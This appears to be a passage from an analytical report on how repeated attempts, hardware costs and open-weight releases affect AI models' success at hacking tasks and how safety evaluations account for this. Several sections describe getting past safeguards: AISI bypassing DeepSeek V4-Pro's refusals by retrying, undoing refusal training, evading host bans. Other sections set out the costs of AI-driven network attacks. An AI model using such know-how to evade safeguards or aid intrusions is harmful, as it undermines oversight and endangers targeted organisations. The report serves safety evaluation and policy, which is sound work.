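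In vulnerability reproduction, dozens of rejected files in a row are a simpler signal that the agent may be stuck. García-Carrasco and colleagues did not test a rule for restarting the agent, but they ran each task three times, which gives some idea of what fresh attempts achieve. The 8-bit Qwen3.8 model succeeded in 8 of 12 runs on the four harder tasks and solved each task at least once. Qwen3.6 27B succeeded in 4 of 12 runs and solved two of the four tasks.

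Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) reports a much larger experiment with a closed model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 28.9% of CyberGym tasks with one attempt and a $2 cost limit, and 66.7% with 30 attempts and no cost limit. Anthropic estimated that 30 attempts cost about $45, or $1.50 each. The average attempt cost less than the $2 limit, which suggests that most of the gain came from repeated attempts rather than from removing the limit.

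### Quantization and the two-hour limit

Quantization means storing a model's parameters at lower precision. A model with 27 billion parameters takes up 54 GB at the usual 16 bits per parameter, 27 GB at 8 bits, and about 14 GB at 4 bits. The 4-bit version fits on a good gaming card. Rounding the parameters can make the model less accurate, but the model usually runs faster because the card reads less data from memory for each token.

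García-Carrasco and colleagues compared five quantized models with their 16-bit originals and found little overall difference in success rate. Out of 30 runs each, the quantized versions succeeded in 17, 19, 18, 15 and 21, and their originals in 18, 18, 14, 14 and 21. Four of the five quantized versions were faster than their originals. The other, a 4-bit version of the 35B model, took more than one and a half times as long, probably because the software had to convert the parameters back to higher precision before each calculation.

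Speed mattered most for Qwen3.8 27B, which reasons at length. At 16 bits it produced 23.3 tokens a second, and seven of its 12 harder runs hit the two-hour limit, including all six on FreeType and OpenSC. At 8 bits it produced 41.5 tokens a second, three runs hit the limit, and successes rose from four to eight.

Faster output explains only two of the four extra successes. One of those runs, on FreeType, used 184,000 output tokens, and the other, on OpenSC, used 180,000. At the slower rate they would have needed

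$$\frac{184{,}000}{23.3} \approx 7{,}900 \text{ s} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{180{,}000}{23.3} \approx 7{,}700 \text{ s},$$

and the limit was 7,200. The other two successful runs used 12,000 and 127,000 tokens. Even the longer of these would have taken about 5,500 seconds to generate at the slower rate, so the 16-bit model had time to find the same answers but didn't.

The 8-bit version's lead on the harder tasks, with eight successes in 12 runs against four, could easily be due to chance. If both versions were equally good, a gap that large would still appear about one time in five. The 8-bit version did worse on the easier tasks, with 13 successes in 18 runs against 17, so the two versions tie at 21 successes overall.

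Some of those losses came from how the model ran commands, not from a failure to find the flaw. On the Wt task, the agent could run its own copy of the program, which hung on some inputs. The 16-bit model often set a time limit on such commands, but the 8-bit version never did, and two of its three runs ended when a command failed to return. García-Carrasco and colleagues suggest that quantization may damage careful habits like this before it damages reasoning about the flaw. The evidence is thin, since the same program hung in runs by seven of the twelve configurations.

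Across the experiment, 23 runs reached the two-hour limit, and none succeeded. García-Carrasco and colleagues had doubled CyberGym's usual one-hour limit because the shorter limit cut off the slowest models most often. A user can let a run continue past two hours, but the card can't be used for new attempts during that time.

### Flaws described in advance

García-Carrasco and colleagues conclude that the models understood the flaws and mostly failed at building files to trigger them. Almost every run they examined named the right function and the missing check within the first few messages, but the task description had often supplied both. The GraphicsMagick description, for example, includes the function name, `ReadMNGImage`, and the condition that triggers the flaw, a LOOP chunk shorter than five bytes. The experiment is therefore good evidence that models struggle to turn a known flaw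 into a working file, but only weak evidence that they could have found the flaw themselves.

Finding a flaw is much harder than reproducing one from a description. When Wang and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 without the descriptions, its success rate fell from about 9% to 3.5%. *CyberGym-E2E*, a later benchmark of 920 flaws, requires agents to discover each flaw as well as trigger and repair it.

Repeated attempts can also help models find previously unknown flaws. In Anthropic's CyberGym experiment, Sonnet 4.5 found such flaws in 5% of cases with one attempt and in over 33% of projects with 30. Nobody has published a comparable test of the small Qwen models, and García-Carrasco and colleagues' three runs per task are too few to predict the results of 30.

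CyberGym also supplies a working copy of the vulnerable program. In *ReproBench* (2026), agents had to obtain a device's built-in software and get it running themselves before attacking it. In 204 of 450 runs, they instead wrote a stand-in program with the same kind of flaw and crashed that.

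## What an attempt costs on one's own hardware

Someone who runs an open-weight model locally pays no fee per attempt, and the electricity for each attempt is cheap. But 250 long attempts can occupy an expensive GPU for three weeks, the strongest open-weight models don't fit on any single GPU, and checking the results can cost more than producing them.

### Electricity, the card and the setup

García-Carrasco and colleagues ran their small Qwen models on an NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card with 96 GB of memory. NVIDIA gives its maximum power as 600 watts. US households paid an average of 18.16 cents per kilowatt-hour in August 2026, according to EIA's *Electricity Monthly Update* (2026), from the US Energy Information Administration. A two-hour run at full power therefore costs

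$$2 \text{ h} \times 0.6 \text{ kW} \times 18.16 \text{ cents/kWh} \approx 22 \text{ cents}.$$

The rest of the computer adds a few cents. Most runs are shorter than two hours. The experiment's 360 runs took about 100 hours of computation in total. At full power, that is about $11 of electricity, or five cents for each of the 211 successes.

The card costs much more than the electricity. TechSpot reported in August 2026 that NVIDIA had raised the card's price to $16,000, from about $8,500 in early 2025, mainly because of a shortage of memory chips. *Why NVIDIA's most powerful GPU is so rarely sold to consumers* (Parvez, 2026) gave the same $16,000 price in late September. Spread over three years of non-stop use, that is 61 cents an hour, so a two-hour run costs $1.22 for the card and 22 cents for electricity. If the card is busy only a tenth of the time, the card's cost for the same run rises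 to about $12. Resale value would lower these figures, but nobody knows what the card will sell for in three years.

One more attempt therefore costs almost nothing for someone who already owns the card for another purpose, such as graphics work, but each attempt is very expensive for someone who buys the card to fix a few bugs.

Setting up the attempts also takes work. Each one needs a fresh copy of the target and limits on what the agent can do to the computer. García-Carrasco and colleagues made most of the file system read-only after the smallest model got into a loop that filled the disk in a preliminary run. Ten hours of a programmer's time at $100 an hour costs as much as the electricity for about 4,600 two-hour runs.

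The tokens needed for a success include those used in the failed runs before it, which tend to be longer than successful ones. On the four harder flaws in the Qwen experiment, a typical failed run used 7.7 million tokens and a typical successful one used 1.0 million. Failed runs used 94% of all the tokens.

The same accounting applies to closed models. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) discusses a search in which Anthropic's closed model Mythos Preview found a flaw in the OpenBSD operating system. The successful run cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. The whole search took 1,000 runs, cost just under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. If "several dozen" means 24 to 48, the search cost at most $417 to $833 per finding.

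### 250 attempts on one card

A single card also limits how many attempts a user can make in a given time. The table below shows how long 250 consecutive attempts at one task would take, based on the median run times on the four harder flaws.

| Model | Median run | 250 runs | Electricity for 250 runs | Successes in 12 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 35B, 16-bit | 538 seconds | 37 hours | $4 | 1 |
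| Qwen3.8 27B, 8-bit | 4,381 seconds | 13 days | $33 | 8 |
| Qwen3.8 27B, 16-bit | 7,200 seconds (the limit) | 21 days | $54 | 4 |

On these flaws, the fastest model in the table has no advantage over the 8-bit Qwen3.8 in computation per success, since both need about 1.8 hours. The fastest model succeeded in one of 12 runs, and Qwen3.8 takes eight times as long per run but succeeds eight times as often. These are rough estimates because they treat the median run as the average and rest on few successes.

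A whole benchmark takes far longer. Brown and colleagues made 75,000 attempts on SWE-bench Lite. That many would take 15 months at 538 seconds each, or 17 years at two hours each. García-Carrasco and colleagues tested only ten of CyberGym's 1,507 flaws, partly because of the time required. At the same pace, their twelve configurations would need about 15,000 hours, or 1.7 years, for the full set.

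### Running attempts in batches

These times assume that the card works on one attempt at a time, which leaves most of its computing power idle. To generate one token, the card has to read from memory all the parameters that the model uses for that token. The 8-bit version of Qwen3.8 27B takes up 27 GB, and the card can read 1,792 GB per second, so it can generate at most

$$\frac{1{,}792}{27} \approx 66$$

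tokens per second for a single attempt. García-Carrasco and colleagues measured 41.5. The calculations for each token take much less time than the reading, so the card spends most of its time waiting for data.

In a batch, the card reads the parameters once to produce the next token of every attempt. Eight attempts can produce nearly eight times as many tokens per second as one. Once the batch is so large that the calculations take longer than the reading, adding attempts slows them all down.

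Memory can limit the batch sooner. Each attempt needs a KV cache, which stores the model's intermediate results for all the text the attempt has read and written, and an agent's log can become very long. With Qwen3.8 27B loaded, the 96 GB card has at most 42 GB left for these caches if the weights are stored at 16 bits, and 69 GB if they are stored at 8 bits. Quantizing the weights therefore also leaves room for more attempts at once. Attempts at the same task can share the cache for their identical opening text.

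If eight attempts fit on the card at once and each runs at three-quarters of its normal speed, the card completes attempts six times as fast. That cuts 21 days to three and a half, and 37 hours to about six. Electricity per attempt also falls to about a sixth. But a two-hour attempt would take two hours and 40 minutes, so a fixed two-hour limit would cut off more attempts. García-Carrasco and colleagues did not test batches, so the real gain for these agents is unknown.

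Models such as Qwen3.5 35B, which use only some of their parameters for each token, benefit less from running attempts in small batches. Different attempts often need different parameters, so the card has to read more of them.

Batching also suits only independent attempts. Wei and colleagues' prompt rewriting, for example, can't start an attempt until the previous one has failed. Stopping at the first success saves less in a batch, because the other attempts are already under way.

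### Which models fit on which card

The best NVIDIA gaming card, the RTX 5090, has 32 GB of memory. The table shows how much memory the parameters of several models need, excluding the KV cache.

| Model | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 18 GB | 9 GB | 5 GB | Gaming card |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 54 GB | 27 GB | 14 GB | Gaming card at 8 or 4 bits |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 70 GB | 35 GB | 18 GB | Gaming card at 4 bits |
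| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 472 GB | 236 GB | 118 GB | Several 96 GB cards |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 5,600 GB | 2,800 GB | 1,400 GB | Large server |

Qwen3.8 27B, the best model in the vulnerability experiment, fits on a 32 GB card at 8 bits but leaves only 5 GB for everything else. That is tight for an agent with a long log and leaves little room for batches. A 4-bit version would use less memory, but Alibaba had not released one for this generation when García-Carrasco and colleagues ran their tests.

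Even gaming cards have become hard to buy. The RTX 5090 launched at $1,999, according to TechRadar's *The RTX PRO 5500 runs the exact same GB202 configuration*. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's RTX 5090 vanishes from online retail in the US* reports that the card disappeared from US online shops in September 2026, and that resellers asked up to $9,500 for it. An older or smaller card can run the 9B model, but that model solved none of the four harder flaws.

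DeepSeek-Coder-V2, the model that Brown and colleagues gave 250 attempts per issue in their 2024 study, has 236 billion parameters. Even at 4 bits, it needs two 96 GB cards, which together cost $32,000. The study's price of under a cent per attempt was what a provider charged, so the best-known result on repeated sampling with an open-weight coding model is not evidence about what a home computer can do.

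The strongest open-weight models are larger still. By the measure in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best closed models on December 3, 2026. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026), on the Chinese news site IT Home, reports that the model has 2.8 trillion parameters and needs about 1.4 terabytes of memory at 4 bits. Fifteen 96 GB cards would barely hold it and would cost $240,000, not including the rest of the server.

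### Owning, renting and paying a host

Most users of large open-weight models therefore rent a server or pay a host (a company that runs the model and charges by the token). The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, compared such prices in July 2026 in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It estimated that a 100-million-token run against a simulated company network costs about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

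These are the prices that the developers advertise for their own hosted services, not the cost of local inference. AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers and warns that real computing costs may differ.

On the harder flaws, a smaller model run locally, the 8-bit Qwen3.8 27B, typically processed 11.2 million tokens in 4,381 seconds. At that rate, 100 million tokens would take roughly 11 hours. Wei and colleagues budgeted $36 to rent an H100 card for eight hours, or $4.50 an hour.

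| Way of processing 100 million tokens | Cost |
|---|---|
| Own card, Qwen3.8 27B, electricity only | $1.18 |
| Own card, in constant use for three years | $7.80 |
| Own card, in use a tenth of the time for three years | $67 |
| Rented card at $4.50 an hour, Qwen3.8 27B | $49 |
| Host, DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 |
| Host, GLM-5.2 | $46 |
| Host, Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 | $85 |

The hosted price of DeepSeek V4-Pro is about the same as the cost of electricity alone for running a 27-billion-parameter model at home. At that price, someone who buys a card to save money will never recover what they paid for it. The comparison is loose, because how fast the card processes tokens depends on how many are new. Only about 150,000 of the 11.2 million tokens in a typical Qwen3.8 run were newly written. Most of the rest were the same log, counted again at each step, which takes much less computation. The rental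 estimate is probably too high, since an H100 is faster than the workstation card, and batching would lower the cost of both owning and renting.

Hosts can charge so little partly because they combine requests from many customers into large batches and keep their cards busy all day. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fireworks, which hosts open-weight models, processes over 40 trillion tokens a day. Some hosts may also sell below cost to attract customers.

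If renting a card costs $4.50 an hour, buying one for $16,000 pays for itself after about 3,600 hours, or five months of constant use. But renting can be faster. If enough cards are available, renting 250 for two hours costs about the same as renting one for 500 hours, which is how long the same work would take an owner with one card.

One Opus 4.5 run costs as much as about 71 DeepSeek V4-Pro runs, but DeepSeek got less far into the simulated network. On shorter tasks that both models solved every time, AISI found that Opus cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek $0.28. DeepSeek was about 45 times cheaper on these tasks, a smaller advantage than in the network runs, perhaps because it used more tokens per task. On tasks that DeepSeek solves only occasionally, the cost of failed attempts would reduce its advantage further.

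### Seven short completions by a small model

When time is limited, a user may have to choose between several attempts by a small model and one by a large one. *Can Repeated Sampling Help Smaller Language Models Outperform Larger Models* (Li, 2026), a bachelor's thesis from Leiden University, tested this choice with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. The models had to continue a line of code in an existing project, using at most ten tokens. In the time the large model took to write one completion, the small model could write seven in Python or six in C#. Li selected the small model's completion with the highest average probability per token, which requires neither tests nor the right answer.

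The score was the textual similarity to the real code, from 0 to 1, averaged over ten samples of 150 tasks in each language.

| Language | One completion, 32B | Selected completion, 7B | Most similar completion, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 0.314 | 0.358 | 0.413 |
| C# | 0.487 | 0.495 | 0.547 |

The small model won on all ten Python samples. In C# it won on seven of ten, and the average difference was small enough to be due to chance. Choosing the completion most similar to the right answer would have raised the scores further, but that requires knowing the answer in advance.

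This is only weak evidence for running small models locally. Text that looks like the real code may not work, and Li didn't test it. A ten-token completion is also very different from an agent's attempt, which can take hours and fail at any step.

The large model was also unusually slow. Li ran the small model on one A100 data-centre card but split the large one across four. The software put different layers on different cards, so the cards mostly worked one at a time. The large model generated up to ten tokens in about 1.5 seconds, or about seven tokens a second including the time to process the prompt. García-Carrasco and colleagues got 23.3 tokens a second from a 27B model on a single card of a newer type. If Li's large model had run three times as fast, the small model could have generated only two completions in the same time.

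The thesis supports the narrower point that someone whose only card can't hold the large model may lose little by using the small one several times, at least for short completions.

### The cost of checking candidates

Cheap attempts produce more candidates, and somebody has to check them. Pesoli and colleagues use "bugonomics" for the economics of finding, proving and fixing software flaws, and they split the cost of a search into stages. Let $C_G$ be the cost of generating $N$ reports of possible flaws, $h$ the hours needed to check one, $w$ the checker's hourly cost and $\pi$ the share of reports that are genuine. The cost per confirmed flaw is then

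$$\frac{C_G + Nhw}{N\pi} = \frac{C_G}{N\pi} + \frac{hw}{\pi}.$$

Free computation removes most of the first term but doesn't change the second. If a smaller share of the reports from extra attempts is genuine, $\pi$ falls and checking costs more per confirmed flaw.

Pesoli and colleagues illustrate this with a search for vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser by Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model. Anthropic submitted 112 reports, of which 22 were confirmed as vulnerabilities. Assuming each report takes between half an hour and two hours to check, at $100 to $250 an hour, checking all 112 costs between $5,600 and $56,000. That is $255 to $2,545 per confirmed vulnerability, excluding the cost of running the model. These are estimates, not Firefox's actual costs.

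The same applies to patches. Suppose a maintainer makes 250 attempts at a bug that her local model fixes 1% of the time, and her tests accept 90% of correct patches and 5% of wrong ones. On average, about 15 patches pass, and about two of those are correct. Reading them all at half an hour each takes more than seven hours and costs about $730 at $100 an hour. If she stops at the first correct one, she still reads about five. Electricity for the 250 attempts costs $33 if each takes as long as a typical 8-bit Qwen3.8 run.

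Computation can also reduce the cost of checking. Pesoli and colleagues note that a person can check a report faster when it includes evidence, such as a file that reproduces a crash. An agent can use extra attempts to produce that evidence, and software can discard reports without it. Checking a captured flag costs practically nothing, so nearly the whole cost is computation.

The person who makes the attempts sometimes leaves the checking to others. Someone with a local model can send a hundred unchecked reports to an open-source project for a few dollars of electricity, and volunteers then have to work out which are real. Pesoli and colleagues expect maintainers' time to become the main limit as reports get cheaper to produce.

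### Control over the model

Local inference also removes the risk that a host will limit the number of requests, block an account, or go offline. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot, the company behind Kimi, stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026 because it had run out of computing capacity. Only the speed of the card limits how many requests a local user can make. No host can withdraw or alter the model between the first attempt and the 250th, and private code never leaves the computer.

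This freedom also removes safeguards. AISI points out that monitoring, filters that block harmful requests, and user bans all depend on controlling access to the model. A developer can train a model to refuse harmful requests, but people with the parameters can often undo that training easily. AISI did not need to do so with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which refused some of the security tasks, mostly ones that involved analysing compiled programs. AISI got past the refusals by retrying a few times.

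Someone who rents a server gets much of the same freedom. The model's developer can't see or stop the attempts, although the rental company can still close the account. With a hosted open-weight model, the host can monitor requests and ban users, but a banned user can switch to another host or run the smaller models on their own graphics card. The safeguards on a closed model are harder to escape because its developer controls all access to it.

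## How safety evaluations account for repeated attempts

A developer that underestimates a closed model can still limit requests, ban users or withdraw the model after release. AISI points out that releasing a model's weights permanently removes these options. People who download the weights can keep making attempts for years, on hardware that will probably get cheaper. Before an open release, testers therefore have to predict the results of far more attempts than they make.

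### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI attempted such a prediction before it released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers imitated an attacker with machine-learning expertise and at least a million dollars' worth of computing. They used reinforcement learning to stop the model from refusing harmful requests, then to make it better at biology or hacking. For hacking, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag puzzles and reserved a set of professional-level puzzles for the final test.

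The hacking training achieved little. On the professional puzzles, the trained model scored within the margin of error of the original and three points below o3, a closed OpenAI model. Removing refusals made no difference because the original model had not refused any of these tasks. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as mismanaging time limits and abandoning promising approaches too early.

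The researchers also tried using more compute on each task. For multiple-choice questions about laboratory work, they used consensus, a majority vote among independent answers, and found that adding more answers to the vote did not improve the score. For hacking, they used a form of best-of-k within a single attempt, in which the model proposed several commands before each step and picked one. This added at most four percentage points. Both methods depend on the model's own judgement, which extra answers don't improve.

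Repeating whole attempts is more promising for capture-the-flag puzzles, because the flag confirms a success. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports coverage at 12 attempts, calculated from 16 runs per puzzle. A puzzle that the model solves in only one of the 16 runs counts as 75% solved under the pass@k formula. For SWE-bench Verified, the model card reports only single attempts, because a real engineer would not have the hidden tests.

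Wallace and colleagues then extended the coverage curve and estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional puzzles at least once, though a caption in the same paper gives the target as 50%. If they fitted the curve to the 16 runs in the model card, the forecast covers more than 20 times as many attempts as the data. Singh and Singh showed how unreliable such forecasts can be in their work on fixed numbers of attempts.

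Wallace and colleagues think a well-resourced attacker could make 367 attempts at a target that can be reset, such as open-source code, but that needing so many would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system. Attacking a resettable target may not require many resources. On SWE-rebench's coding tasks, gpt-oss-120b cost 19 cents per attempt, and at that price 367 attempts would cost about $70.

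OpenAI also ran the model 30 times on each of five simulated networks, and it never completed an attack unaided. But 30 failures can't rule out a low success rate. A model that succeeds on 1% of attempts would fail all 30 about 74% of the time, yet an attacker who made 300 attempts with it would have a 95% chance of at least one success.

### How the results affected the release

Wallace and colleagues write that their findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also reviewed the tests. The argument was partly about absolute risk. The trained versions of gpt-oss generally scored below o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below "High", the level at which it treats a capability as a serious danger under its safety policy.

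The other part was about marginal risk, the risk the release would add beyond that of models already available. In biology, the open-weight models DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking scored about as well as gpt-oss on most tests. In hacking, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss only with o3, so the study has no direct evidence on whether it was a better hacking tool than existing open-weight models. They also warn that risk could reach a dangerous level over a series of releases, even if each adds only a little.

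Outside reviewers had asked for more evidence about repeated attempts. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, made 17 recommendations, including that OpenAI plot biology and hacking scores against compute. METR says OpenAI did this for one evaluation, the biology vote, but the published paper also has curves for capture-the-flag puzzles.

METR also asked what score would count as High. OpenAI replied that it had internal thresholds for biology but did not share them. Outsiders therefore can't work out how many attempts gpt-oss would need to reach High, even with a complete curve of score against number of attempts. METR did its review under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI approval over the published text.

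### AISI's comparison of open and closed models

In the July 2026 study that also compared prices, AISI measured how far the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro trailed closed models in security skills. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The easiest 18 tasks need only a general technical background, and the hardest eight are for experts with at least ten years' experience.

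AISI reports the average success rate on these tasks. Running five attempts makes that average more reliable, but it doesn't show how much an attacker gains by trying five times. A model that solved each of the 70 tasks exactly once in five attempts would score 20%, although an attacker using it could have solved them all.

GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, closed models that were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

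The longer test was The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than the older Sonnet 4.5. AISI concluded that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

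AISI thinks its set-up probably underestimates the open-weight models slightly, because it did not tune the scaffold or the models for these tasks. OpenAI got only small gains from training gpt-oss, which supports the view that the underestimate is slight. But Zhuo and colleagues' training helped Qwen3-32B much more, so the underestimate could be larger for a model that has had less training as an agent.

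### Later results for Kimi

The open-weight Kimi K3 did better a few weeks later in tests by AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading US models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten runs, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven.

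ExploitBench tests whether models can build attacks on 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. Kimi K3 never ran its own code on the target, while the leading models did so on 20 of the 41 on average. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, reports that Kimi K3 handled long tasks better than GLM-5.2 but had no verified successes on the hardest set.

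Moonshot, Kimi's developer, released the parameters of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in November. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company announced that it had reduced the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. In December, however, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found it level with a closed model from June on three new simulated networks. Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, gives AISI's counts of complete attacks:

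| Simulated network | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Company network with antivirus, starting inside | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Similar network, starting outside without a password | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Well-secured network with no planted weakness | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

With so few runs, either model could be somewhat better than the other. AISI used Kimi as released, and it refused none of the tasks, so Moonshot's reductions did not prevent these attacks.

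Each attempt could use up to 200 million tokens, and a successful one cost about $42. If failed attempts cost the same, an attacker starting from outside would spend about $420 per success, since only one attempt in ten worked. That is still little money for access to a company's network, provided that the failed attempts have no consequences.

OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra models broke into the well-secured network in every run they completed, while Kimi failed all 12 of its runs. Kimi might eventually succeed with more attempts, but the 12 runs give no indication of how many it would need.

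### Whether more attempts close the gap

Extra attempts can make a weaker model look almost as good as a stronger one on a task that both can do. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in 10% of runs and the best closed model in 70%. If those were their true rates and the network could be reset, their chances of at least one success would be:

| Attempts | Kimi K3 | Best closed model | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
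| 1 | 10% | 70% | 60 |
| 2 | 19% | 91% | 72 |
| 5 | 41% | 99.8% | 59 |
| 10 | 65% | 100% | 35 |
| 20 | 88% | 100% | 12 |

The gap first widens, because a second attempt raises the stronger model's success rate more, then closes because that rate can't exceed 100%. The first column of percentages is based on only one success in ten runs, so Kimi K3's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to over 40%.

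A stronger model can also use extra attempts to solve a benchmark's harder tasks, so its coverage may keep rising. Weaker models still gained on Claude Opus 4.6 in SWE-rebench's coding tasks. With five attempts instead of one, Devstral Small's deficit fell from 26 percentage points to seven, and DeepSeek-V3.2 moved slightly ahead. But hidden tests identified the successful attempts, and nobody has published the same comparison for security tasks.

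Longer attempts may instead favor newer models. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic budgets of 5 to 100 million tokens per attempt, depending on the benchmark. When an agent's log became too long, the model replaced the older parts with a summary and continued. Newer models usually benefited more from the large budgets, mainly because they solved harder tasks and did so more consistently.

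McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long attempt (serial compute) with several separate attempts that share the same total budget (parallel compute). In the table, each of the ten parallel attempts gets a tenth of the tokens, and a task counts as solved if any of them succeeds. The scores are averages over six models.

| Benchmark | One long attempt | Ten short attempts |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 50.1% | 78.4% |
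| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 62.5% | 65.3% |

Splitting the budget helped most on the first two benchmarks, where the model only writes an answer. On the other three, the model works in an environment that keeps its files and programs from one step to the next, so it has to redo that work in each new attempt. McFadyen and colleagues call such tasks "stateful". Wei and colleagues use the same word for targets that can't be reset, but an evaluator can reset these benchmark environments between attempts.

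The biggest gains are also the hardest to use, because someone has to identify the correct answer. A flag or a test can do this on some tasks, but a patient reading ten medical answers has no such check. McFadyen and colleagues measured the value of a check within a single attempt on Humanity's Last Exam. Letting the model give more answers after its first added 25 points when it was told whether each one was right, and nine when it wasn't.

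On all five benchmarks, newer models tended to gain less from splitting the budget across several attempts. Three of the newest models did worse on FrontierMath with ten short attempts than with one long one, though the set has only 12 problems. Newer models solve more tasks on the first attempt, which leaves less to gain, and they make better use of a long attempt.

If open-weight models behave like the older closed ones, separate attempts would narrow their gap with closed models and longer attempts would widen it. This is a guess, because McFadyen and colleagues tested only closed models and did not compare serial and parallel compute on security tasks. AISI's July test gives a little evidence on long attempts. When AISI raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens and used its full set of 96 tasks, each open-weight model still matched the same closed models as before, so the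 larger budget did not noticeably change the gap in months, even if it raised every model's scores.

### The case for reporting a curve

A single score doesn't show whether a model was unable to do a task or ran out of tokens. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (Folkerts, Payne et al., 2026) reports that raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved models' progress by up to 59% on The Last Ones, one of its attack scenarios. Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps at 10 million tokens, so an improvement of that size would take it to almost 16. Progress was still rising at 100 million tokens, and a user needs no skill to raise the limit.

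AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures the length of task, in human working time, that models complete 80% of the time. For the best models, this rose from about two hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. Over the past year, the trend in this measure was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget. A government that based its safety judgements on the smaller budget would underestimate both what the models can do and how fast they are improving.

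McFadyen and colleagues therefore recommend reporting success at a range of budgets, along with the rules for resubmitting answers and the feedback the model gets. Wei and colleagues similarly call for varying the attacker's budget. Results across a range of budgets remain useful as computing gets cheaper, which matters most for open-weight models because the developer can't withdraw them after release. A budget that only a state could afford at release may be within a criminal group's means two years later.

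A single long test is affordable, but repeating many tasks enough times to detect rare successes is expensive. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and less than $60 at most. About 8% of the tasks in that study needed more than 10 million tokens. At $10 a run, 367 attempts at each of 70 tasks would cost about $257,000.

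AISI and Irregular suggest also plotting the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. When the token budget per attempt is small, this cost is high because few attempts succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when the extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that will fail anyway. The lowest point shows roughly how long a sensible attacker would let each attempt run before starting another.

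### Where a curve overstates the risk

A coverage curve assumes that a failed attempt doesn't reduce the attacker's chances of succeeding later. That is accurate for an attacker searching downloaded software for flaws, but not for one trying to break into a company. AISI's simulated networks have no defenders, and setting off an alert has no consequences for the model. Kimi K3.1 Pro's three successes in ten runs on the first company network would imply a 97% chance of at least one success in ten attempts. If half of all failures led the company to shut the attacker out, the chance would fall to 46%, however many attempts the attacker was prepared to make. If every failure led to a shutout, the chance would be 30%.

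The same problem affects a curve for a single long attempt, though less severely. An agent that uses 100 million tokens on one network may try hundreds of commands that fail, and on a real network any of them could alert defenders. The benefit of a longer attempt is therefore also uncertain when a network is monitored.

Evaluators could address this by treating the two kinds of compute separately. They would report coverage over many attempts for software that an attacker can copy, and the success rate of first attempts for live systems. Tests on live systems would vary only the length of the attempt and preferably include defenders. OpenAI's gpt-oss study described 367 attempts as feasible in the first setting and a deterrent in the second, but it did not measure the second separately.

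A low success rate on the first attempt is still little reassurance when there are many targets, because an attacker locked out of one company can move on to the next. An attacker with a 10% chance at each of 100 similar companies would expect to break into ten of them, on average, with one attempt at each. In this case, the average success rate that AISI reports is a better guide than coverage, as long as the companies don't warn each other.
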